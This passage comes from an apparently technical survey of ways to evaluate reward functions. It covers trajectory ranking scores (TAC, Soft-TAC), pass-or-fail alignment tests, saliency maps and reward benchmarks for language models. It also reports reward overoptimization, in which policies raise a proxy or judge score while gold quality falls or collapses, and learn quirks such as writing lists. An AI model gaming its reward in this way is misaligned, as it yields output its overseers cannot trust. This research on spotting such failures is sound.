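Agreement of 77% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 and a Pearson distance of 0.35, and agreement of 63% to a correlation of 0.40 and a distance of 0.55. By the triangle inequality, any single reward would be at least 0.18 from one of the two people's rewards in the first case, and at least 0.27 in the second. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and annotators may see more close comparisons than a random sample would contain, so people's underlying values may be closer than these figures suggest. Even so, an ε of 0.05 looks optimistic for any proxy meant to represent everyone.

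Averaging people's rewards does not remove the conflict. Suppose six people want the agent in the two-state task to be in state 1 and have the reward R, while four want it in state 0 and have −R. The average is 0.6R − 0.4R = 0.2R. Since the measures ignore scale, this average is at distance 0 from the majority and at distance 1, the maximum, from the minority. If the four care twice as strongly, the average becomes 0.6R − 0.8R = −0.2R and favors them instead. The result depends on how strongly each person cares compared with the others, which none of the four measures can show because they all discard scale. Standard reward models do not handle the problem well either. Casper and colleagues note that these models treat disagreement as noise, so the majority wins.

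A single person can also lack a fixed reward. Preferences change over time and depend on circumstances that the examples leave out. They can also be incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a career in medicine and one in music, and still have none after the medical salary rises by a dollar. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra dollar should have made medicine better. Returns are numbers, so one option's return is always higher than the other's or exactly equal to it, and a single reward function cannot represent incomplete preferences. A set of reward functions can, if one option counts as better only when every reward in the set ranks it higher.

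Other goals are clear and complete, but no reward for single transitions can express them. Suppose that a program repeatedly chooses between equally qualified candidates from groups A and B, and its owner wants it to choose each group half the time. Let the rewards for the two choices be r_A and r_B. If the program chooses A with probability p, the expected reward per choice is

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B.

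If r_A is larger, the best policy always chooses A, and if r_B is larger, it always chooses B. If they are equal, a fair split is optimal, but so is choosing A every time. No values of r_A and r_B therefore make the fair split the only optimal policy. The owner can fix this by adding the number of past choices from each group to the state and penalising imbalance. A reward function can then express the goal, though over a much larger set of states, and the evaluator needs coverage data that include the running totals.

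When several groups have legitimate and conflicting claims, an evaluator can report the distance from each group's reward instead of looking for one ground truth. For example, reporting distances of 0.1 for patients and 0.6 for nurses is more useful than reporting a single distance from the average of their rewards. This approach still requires a reward function for each group, and patients and nurses are no better than anyone else at assigning numbers to single transitions.

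## Evaluating a reward against human rankings or by inspection

People can often say which of two outcomes is better even when they cannot score a robot's every movement. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such judgements as the reference. A person ranks some trajectories, the evaluator ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward function, and TAC measures how well the two rankings agree. Other evaluators ask a few pass-or-fail questions or examine how the reward function computes its values.

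### How TAC works

TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. The evaluator takes every pair of trajectories that the person compared and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (P), the pairs they put in opposite orders (Q), the ties that occur only under the reward (X₀) and the ties that occur only in the person's ranking (Y₀). Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

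The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The person need not compare every pair.

The items can also be gambles (probability distributions over trajectories), which the evaluator ranks by expected return. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a completed drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Anyone would put these three in the same order as their returns, so TAC is 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of a completed drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which places it above staying parked. But most people would rather stay at home than crash on one trip in ten. Adding this gamble to the other three items therefore puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and TAC falls to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

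The score depends on which gamble the evaluator includes. Suppose the person prefers staying parked to each of these:

| Chance of a crash | Expected return | P | Q | X₀ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20% | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the gamble ties with staying parked, so TAC is 5/√(6 × 5). In the last row, the gamble is so dangerous that even this reward ranks it below staying parked, so the fault no longer lowers the score.

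Gambles are useful because a ranking of outcomes that are certain doesn't show how much worse one is than another. With only the three original outcomes, the return for a crash could be −1 or −1,000,000 and TAC would still be 1. A 10% risk of a crash is worse than staying parked only if the return for a crash is below −90, and a risk of one in 10,000 is worse only if that return is below −99,990.

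### When shaping changes the score

Potential shaping does not change the order of infinite trajectories that start in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues proved that TAC stays the same under all potential shaping exactly when the two items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it never changes TAC on infinite trajectories.

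In the two-state task, suppose a person's ranking follows R, and the evaluator grades a copy of R shaped with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 20. There are four trajectories, one for each combination of starting state and policy ("always go to 1" or "always go to 0"). Comparing all four gives P = 3, Q = 1 and Y₀ = 2, so TAC is 2/√(4 × 6), or 0.41, even though nothing is wrong with the shaped reward. Comparing only trajectories with the same start gives a TAC of 1. Episode return correlation has the same weakness.

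People can only watch clips of finite length, so some shaping remains in the return: after T steps, it includes γᵀ times the potential of the final state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 200 steps, this term is 13% of the final state's potential, which could reverse the order of two similar clips.

### The Hungry-Thirsty study

Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners designed their most recent reward by trial and error, training an agent on each version to see what it did. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC could help people choose between rewards without training an agent.

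The study used Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Eleven practitioners watched 12 trajectories in the order a domain expert had supposedly ranked them, then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. Each participant worked under all three conditions in the table. The plot showed where the two rankings differed.

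| Information about each reward | Chose the better reward | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward function and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward function, TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant. Participants also finished 40% to 50% faster on average with TAC, but this difference was not significant. The measured times also excluded the work of producing a ranking. Three participants made no mistakes even without TAC.

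The study shows that people can use a TAC score, but it was an easy test of the score. The researchers used the number of steps without hunger both to produce the expert's ranking and to decide which reward was better, so the expert's ranking contained no human error. The two rewards in most pairs also differed widely in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for fewer than 2 steps on average, compared with 30 to 52 steps for the better one.

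Muslimani and colleagues also checked whether 12 trajectories are enough. They computed TAC for 54 rewards on small sets of trajectories and compared the resulting order of the rewards with the order from a set of 1,200:

| Trajectories | Average rank correlation with the full set |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

Ties aside, a correlation of 0.83 means that the small set reverses the order of about 9% of pairs of rewards. Twelve trajectories can therefore separate a good reward from a terrible one, but not two similar rewards. Using 25 trajectories instead of 12 cuts the reversals to about 4%. Sorting them takes about 84 comparisons instead of about 29, which one person can still do.

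The small sets worked as well as they did partly because the researchers chose varied trajectories. They trained agents partway on the true count of steps without hunger, then took four trajectories each from the low, medium and high scorers. An evaluator without a true count cannot sort trajectories this way, so Muslimani and colleagues suggest using human demonstrations or agents partly trained on several different rewards. But if none of these trajectories contains a particular mistake, the evaluator cannot learn from the ranking how the reward treats that mistake.

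### Tuning and learning rewards with TAC

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs, 15 of which were shown to participants. After every change of weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the TAC score.

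Agents trained on the TAC group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. The control group had five members. Its mean and standard error were both 0.20, which is only possible if one member's reward nearly always worked and the other four members' rewards nearly always failed. The control group could also see which pairs it had wrong, so the benefit came from reducing that information to one number. (Without ties, TAC is twice the share of correct pairs, minus 1.) Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

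Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned TAC into a training objective. TAC itself cannot guide gradient descent, because it does not change until two trajectories swap places. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the sudden change with a smooth curve and maximises the average of

y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))),

where y is 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. As α grows, this average approaches TAC.

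Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry training in how it treats a pair that the model gets badly wrong. If the model has the order wrong by 5 points of return, the Bradley–Terry gradient has a strength of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC gradient is only about 0.0002, so training almost ignores the pair. This is useful when the person ranked the pair incorrectly, but it also means that training does little to correct the model's own large mistakes.

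The researchers proved that, for very large α, mislabelled pairs do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, provided that some reward fits all the correct labels and each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof does not cover errors that most people share. Casper and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which evaluators overlook an option's merits 60% of the time.

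On human data, the choice of training objective made little difference:

| Task | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

None of the differences between the two objectives, Soft-TAC and Bradley–Terry, is statistically significant, and both fall far short of the environment's own reward. Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its best laps averaged 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for Bradley–Terry, but the labels for fast driving there came from recorded lap times, not people's opinions.

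Once a reward has been trained to maximise TAC, a high TAC on the same comparisons is weak evidence that the reward is good. An evaluator needs to hold back some comparisons, preferably of trajectories unlike those used in training.

### What a ranking cannot tell an evaluator

Some researchers treat a human ranking as more than a substitute for the true reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defines a human-aligned reward as one that faithfully reflects someone's intended preferences over trajectories. This makes the person's preferences the standard, without assuming that a true reward function exists. The evaluator still has only a sample of those preferences, and the person may have expressed them badly.

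Rankings of short clips can be misleading because people do not judge the clips by adding up rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that human choices fit better with a model based on regret, here meaning how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best possible decisions. Suppose the correct reward is −1 for every step until a robot reaches a door. In one three-step clip the robot walks towards the door, and in another it starts in the same place and walks away. Both clips have a return of −3, but people would prefer the first, so the correct reward would get a lower TAC score for producing a tie. Complete trajectories avoid this problem because the robot that walks away takes longer to arrive, but they also take longer to watch.

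A ranking also gives every pair the same weight, however much better one trajectory is than the other. Suppose a person ranks 100 trajectories and a learned reward ranks them in the same order, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so TAC is (4,851 − 99)/4,950 = 0.96. But an agent that chooses the trajectory with the highest learned reward will choose the worst one. Adding gambles to the ranking can show how strong the person's preferences are, but only among the outcomes in those gambles.

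This example also shows that TAC alone cannot give a useful regret guarantee, and neither TAC paper offers one. Even a perfect score guarantees nothing about trajectories outside the ranking. In the two-state task, B and R both rank "always go to 1" above "always go to 0", so B's TAC on those two trajectories is 1. But B's optimal policy alternates between the states and has a regret of 0.67. Zero regret is guaranteed only if the rankings agree on every possible distribution of trajectories from the same start, and no one can collect such a ranking.

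In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used TAC with a ground-truth reward instead of a human ranking. Their method asks a language model to propose features for a reward, then learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. To evaluate the learned reward, they ranked 500 real trajectories by return under it and under the true reward. The 500 trajectories form 124,750 pairs, far more than a person could judge. Used this way, TAC is a direct measure like episode return correlation, but it compares the order of the returns instead of their values.

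They preferred TAC to training policies because training takes a lot of computation in their tasks, which include setting pandemic rules and insulin doses. They also argue that TAC covers the whole ranking, while training a policy tests only the top of it. But the top matters most for an agent that will train until it finds the best policy. On one insulin reward, their method reached a TAC of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. Their method's reward clearly orders trajectories better, but the scores do not measure how much better the resulting treatment would be.

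### Pass-or-fail tests

An evaluator who only wants to catch serious errors can use a single comparison that nobody disputes. Knox's example is that staying parked is better than driving halfway to the destination and crashing. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way gave the crash a higher return. This happens when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for crashing. For example, if a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for crashing, the crash has a return of 3 and staying parked has a return of 0.

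The other two rewards failed a test based on gambles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to find a reward's indifference point, the probability p of success at which it values a gamble and a safe option equally:

G(safe) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure).

One of the two rewards gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Ignoring the small penalty per step and counting a parked car as 0, the indifference point is p = 10/11. At that point, driving with one collision for every ten successful crossings scores the same as staying parked. An evaluator can compare this collision rate with the accident rates of human drivers.

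These tests require only a judgement that everyone accepts, not a true reward. A reward that ranks the crash higher is wrong whatever else people want, so failing the test is conclusive. Passing is only weak evidence, since a reward can get one comparison right and many others wrong. Muslimani and colleagues developed TAC partly because the earlier tests of this kind, by Knox and MacGlashan, detect misalignment but don't measure its extent.

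In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test, like a driving test, that an agent can pass only if it is aligned. They call an agent aligned to within ε if its regret under the human's reward is at most ε from every state. This definition makes the human's reward the ground truth. If the human can state that reward, the evaluator can derive the test directly from it. If not, the evaluator can first infer the reward from the human's preferences, but then the test is only as good as the inferred reward.

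The test assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses. Each feature describes something about the state, and the human's reward defines a set of acceptable weights. In the two-state task, with one weight for being in each state, an agent is aligned with R exactly when the weight for state 1 is larger. To check this, the test only needs to ask whether the agent prefers staying in state 1 to staying in state 0. An agent that values both states equally must fail the test, because it might do anything.

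The same example shows how much the assumptions matter. An agent with reward B also prefers staying in state 1, so it passes the test, but it then runs back and forth to collect the bonus. The bonus depends on movement between the states, which is not one of the shared features.

When the assumptions hold, passing the exact test guarantees zero regret, which no TAC score on a finite set of trajectories can do. Brown and colleagues also proved that a human who can build the test environments needs only two to check alignment across an infinite family of environments. However, they showed that an evaluator who can only ask what the agent would do in each state cannot verify exact alignment. Muslimani and colleagues object that the test checks only optimal behaviour. F, the reward with an extra penalty for leaving state 1, would count as aligned with R even though it could mislead an agent that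 is still learning.

### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

An evaluator can also look for faults in the reward function itself. One reason Michaud and colleagues give for inspecting the reward instead of the trained policy is that a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger on the way to the airport in a strange city may know where the car is going without being able to predict any of the driver's turns.

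To inspect a reward function, they first make a saliency map, which shows how much the predicted reward changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For small images they calculate this from the gradient for each pixel, and for video games they blur one region of the screen at a time. They use the map to form a hypothesis about what the reward function responds to, then test it with counterfactual inputs, which are handmade transitions that might never occur in the task.

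In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid towards a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. A neural network trained on this reward reproduced it closely, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after each move. Computing the true reward also requires the image before the move, because the agent hides the goal once it arrives. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was.

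Tests on counterfactual inputs supported the guess. When the researchers erased the goal, the network output about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the network output about 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was strongly negative.

Despite this seemingly serious fault, policies trained on the network did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a new grid that always had two goals. The network's values there were wrong, but covering a goal still scored slightly higher than not covering one, which was enough to guide the agent. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would then head for that object.

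The result was similar in the Atari game Seaquest. The learned reward relied on the score display, and its output became noisy when the researchers removed the display. With the display present, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 712 points, or 41% of the 1,746 points from training on the true reward. Without the display, it scored 540 points, or 58% of the 934 from training on the true reward. Removing the most important feature in the saliency map therefore did not make the learned reward less useful relative to the true one.

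Saliency maps are therefore better at showing how a reward function works than at predicting what an agent will do. They treat every change in output as important, whether or not it affects behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the method can miss problems and give a false sense of security.

Inspection also needs a reference, because the inspector has to know what the reward should depend on. In the grid, the researchers could tell that the learned rule was wrong because they had the code for the true one. People often know what a reward should depend on even when they cannot write one. A driving instructor may be unable to score every movement of a car but can say that the reward for braking should not depend on the brake light on the dashboard.

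### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Shaping makes a reward hard to read because it spreads large positive and negative values over transitions that do not affect the optimal policy. Jenner and Gleave address this by searching for the simplest reward that differs from the original only by potential shaping. They use gradient descent to find the potential that minimises an objective, such as the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, or the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The user can look at both results and keep whichever is clearer.

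In the two-state task, R and its shaped version R' have the same simplest form under the first cost:

| Transition | R | R' | Simplest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average absolute value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

The last column is easy to read: staying in state 1 is good, staying in state 0 is bad, and moving between them is neutral. But the designer wrote a different reward, so an inspector should judge what this one encourages and not expect to recognise the numbers.

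Jenner and Gleave tried the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They added several kinds of shaping to this reward, including random potentials, and recovered a reward close to the original each time. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the method removed two simple kinds of shaping exactly, apart from a constant.

Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. On the grid, a reward learned from preferences still looked noisy after simplification, and one learned from demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was even further from the true reward. The results were better in Mountain Car, where the simplified rewards were noisy but much easier to follow. Because shaping cannot account for the remaining noise, Jenner and Gleave conclude that it probably reflects real errors in what the models learned.

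The simplified reward can still mislead someone who wants to predict training. Shaping affects how quickly an agent learns, so an agent with limited training might behave differently under the original and simplified rewards. The set of equivalent rewards can also be too small, since S'-redistribution is harmless too if the evaluator knows the transition probabilities. Including it might remove more of the noise, but the result would then be valid only in that environment.

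Plots also show less of the reward on larger tasks. On the grid, the researchers could plot the reward for every transition. Mountain Car has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward only along an expert's trajectories. Such a plot would miss a false peak away from the expert's route, like the one in Mirage.

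## Reward models for language models

RLHF treats a language model's whole response to a prompt as a single action that ends the episode, so an evaluator needs no transition model. This makes reward equivalence much simpler than in control tasks, but a ground-truth reward is just as hard to obtain, because nobody has a list of correct scores for chatbot answers. Researchers instead use people's choices, stronger models' judgements, answers that a program can check, or a larger reward model.

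### Equivalent rewards when each prompt is a separate task

In a one-step problem, potential shaping can only add a number that depends on the prompt. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so this doesn't change which response is best. An evaluator can remove these shifts by subtracting the average score for each prompt from the scores of its responses, which replaces EPIC's canonical form.

Suppose two reward models score a worse and a better response to each of two prompts:

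| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Either model, minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, worse | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Easy prompt, better | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard prompt, worse | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Hard prompt, better | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The raw scores have a correlation of −0.92 and a Pearson distance of 0.98, almost the maximum. After the subtraction, the distance is 0. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) centre scores this way in *PoEM*, averaging over a few responses sampled for each prompt.

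Scale needs more care. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, and the policy π maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the response and β the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, so it grows as the two models' probabilities drift apart. The best policy is

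π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding c to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the shift cancels. A change of scale does not cancel. If two answers are equally likely at the start, score 0 and 1, and β is 1, the better one ends up with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. If the scores are 0 and 10, it ends up with 0.99995.

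Multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing β, the weight on the KL penalty, by 10. EPIC assigns R and 10R a distance of 0, which is therefore appropriate only if the engineer will retune β. Some training methods remove the scale automatically. The usual form of GRPO, a common policy gradient method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A prompt whose scores differ by 0.01 then has as much influence as one whose scores differ by 1.

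### Ranking accuracy and its references

A measure of distance between reward functions, such as EPIC, needs a reference score for every response. Most evaluators therefore use ranking accuracy, which needs only preference labels. Each test item has a prompt, one preferred response and one or more rejected ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the preferred response the highest score. A model that scores at random passes half the time when there are two responses and a quarter of the time when there are four.

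Prompt shifts don't affect ranking accuracy, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. Like TAC, it also doesn't depend on the size of the differences. A model that scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 is as accurate as a model that scores them 1 and 0. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, training on the first model raises the better answer's probability only to 0.5025, compared with 0.73 for the second. Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance concerns the speed of training, but here the small difference in scores also limits the final probability.

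*RewardBench 2*, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators released in 2025, shows how many kinds of reference a single accuracy score can contain. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What decides which response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the constraint |
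| Maths | 183 | A majority vote of model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics applied by a model, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The way the developers produced the responses |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checking |

About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The developers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models, because a benchmark that reuses those tests' prompts could appear to predict their results without measuring anything general. For Factuality, they asked GPT-4o which responses were accurate, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose the most accurate of four. They discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but it leaves any errors the models share and may remove the questions on which a reward model most needs testing.

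For the Focus domain, a model slightly rewrote the prompt, and its answers to the altered prompt became the rejected responses to the original. The developers checked this procedure by hand but did not check every item. The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers. Ties is the only domain where the size of the score differences counts.

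In a separate test on 977 prompts, the developers found that reward models tend to rank responses from the language model they were built on higher than other reward models do. They therefore took the benchmark's responses from 20 models. For the precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that a well-written answer that breaks the instruction is not compared with a poor one that follows it.

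### What a benchmark score predicts

A reward model can improve a language model's output without further training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its tests gave larger gains from this method in maths and coding. *RewardBench 2* reports a much larger test, in which 113 reward models chose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

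They deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the responses. Stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference, and the tasks no longer correlated well even with one another. The 0.87 figure may therefore not hold for a strong model on easy tasks.

Training gave different results. The developers used PPO to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The language model scored 54.1 on the evaluation tasks before training.

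| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different starting model or prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The individual scores give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 models. Without the three that the developers had trained on reversed preferences, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but among the working ones, higher scores were associated with worse policies. The three reward models that were best at choosing among 16 responses produced the three lowest-scoring policies in this group of 14.

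The mismatch between reward model and policy explains most of this reversal. Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The developers advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024 to find measures that predict the results of RLHF. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that Frick and colleagues validated PPE with an offline method, which trains on a fixed set of responses instead of new ones from the changing policy. Across the 14 working reward models above, the correlation with the policy's score is −0.72 for PPE's questions with checkable answers and −0.29 for its human preferences. Wen and colleagues also questioned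 in 2024 whether accuracy predicts training results.

### Tests with several policies and judges

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They tried to make ranking accuracy a better measure by leaving out errors that should do little harm. Suppose the policy's current responses to a prompt have an average score of 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.2 to a good response and 0.3 to a bad one. The order is wrong, but training generally makes below-average responses less likely, so neither should gain much probability. The adjusted measure ignores this error, but would count it if the scores were 0.7 and 0.8.

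The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Shang and colleagues measured both accuracy and improvement against the same ground truth, another reward model called ArmoRM, so the weak correlations are not due to a mismatch between two references. They found similar trends with a different ground-truth model and with a GPT model as the judge.

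Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. The accuracies of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, although its reward kept rising.

The judges' reasons suggested an explanation. A judge might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but give its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write more lists. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were sound as well:

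| Measure | Correlation with the trained policies' scores |
|---|---|
| Correct choice | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Correct choice with sound reasons | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The contrast is smaller than it looks because it depends heavily on the policy that collapsed. For the other six policies, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 when only the choice must be correct, and 0.81 to 0.92 when the reasons must also be sound. Checking the reasons still helps, and would have given warning of the collapse, but six or seven policies are too few for a precise comparison.

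The new measure also needs a new reference, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because its reasons were compared with ones it had written. Lai and colleagues did, however, check its verdicts against human annotators.

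Another way to improve a benchmark is to make its reference more specific. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a reward model follows one user's criteria when the responses are of similar overall quality. One user's criteria are a narrower target than general quality, and a benchmark can state them more exactly.

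### Gold reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton popularised a substitute for human judgement that is now common. They treated one reward model, the gold model, as the ground truth and trained policies on another, the proxy. They found that optimising the proxy too far could lower the gold score while the proxy score kept rising. Unlike a panel of people, a gold model can score any number of new responses at every stage of training.

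In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the method to creative writing. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs of stories and trained smaller judges on those labels, some that only named the better story and others that reasoned first.

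The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the non-reasoning judges were better in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold judge. More training made a judge more accurate but did not always improve the policy trained with it. One reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

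All of this depends on the gold judge, which was also of the kind that does not reason and came from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues therefore asked a larger model to compare stories by the best policies from two of the settings:

| Size of the judges that trained the policies | Win rate implied by gold ratings | Win rate under the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 69% | 43% |
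| 14 billion parameters | 82% | 63% |

Both columns give the share of comparisons won by the policy whose judge did not reason. The implied rates come from the usual Elo formula, which is related to the Bradley–Terry model. Each figure in the last column is rough because it is based on only 40 stories, but most of the advantage has disappeared. Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive and limit their main result to the gold judge they used. They also found that 94% of one highly rated policy's outputs began with the same line, which might not bother someone reading a single story but would bother a user asking for many.

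The gold judge was trained on stories written by people, and its 79% agreement was measured only on such stories. As training changed what the policies wrote, the judge's accuracy on their stories became unknown.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) checked its gold reward against judges from several model families, using pairs of responses from its own training runs. It reports that, on 556 pairs, an additional judge agreed with two others on 86% and 88% of the decided cases, and those two agreed with each other on 88%. This check supports the gold reward better than a test on old data would, because it covers the responses that training produced. The agreement shows that the gold reward isn't peculiar to one model, though judges from different companies may still share a bias toward long or confident answers.

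### Answers that a program can check

Automatic checks provide an imperfect ground truth, even for maths problems with known answers and programs with tests. If the answer to a maths problem is 12, a checker might give a reward of 1 to a response that ends in 12 and 0 to any other. It may then reject "12.0" or "twelve", and it may accept a response that reaches 12 through two errors that cancel. Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In *RewardBench 2*, even a language model had trouble with differences in rounding and units when grading maths answers, so the developers checked every item by hand.

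Such errors affect both training and evaluation. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a checker that rejects correct answers deprives the policy of useful feedback. It then examines how the apparent gain from training changes when different scorers grade the same responses. Because the responses are fixed, any change in the gain must come from the scorer.

Even with a correct checker, designers must decide how to reward partial success. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave nothing unless the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained with the stricter reward could learn both. When the two constraints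 were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

Checkable answers are most useful for grading another reward during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct without access to the answer key. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They calibrated theirs on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept it fixed while using it to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B.

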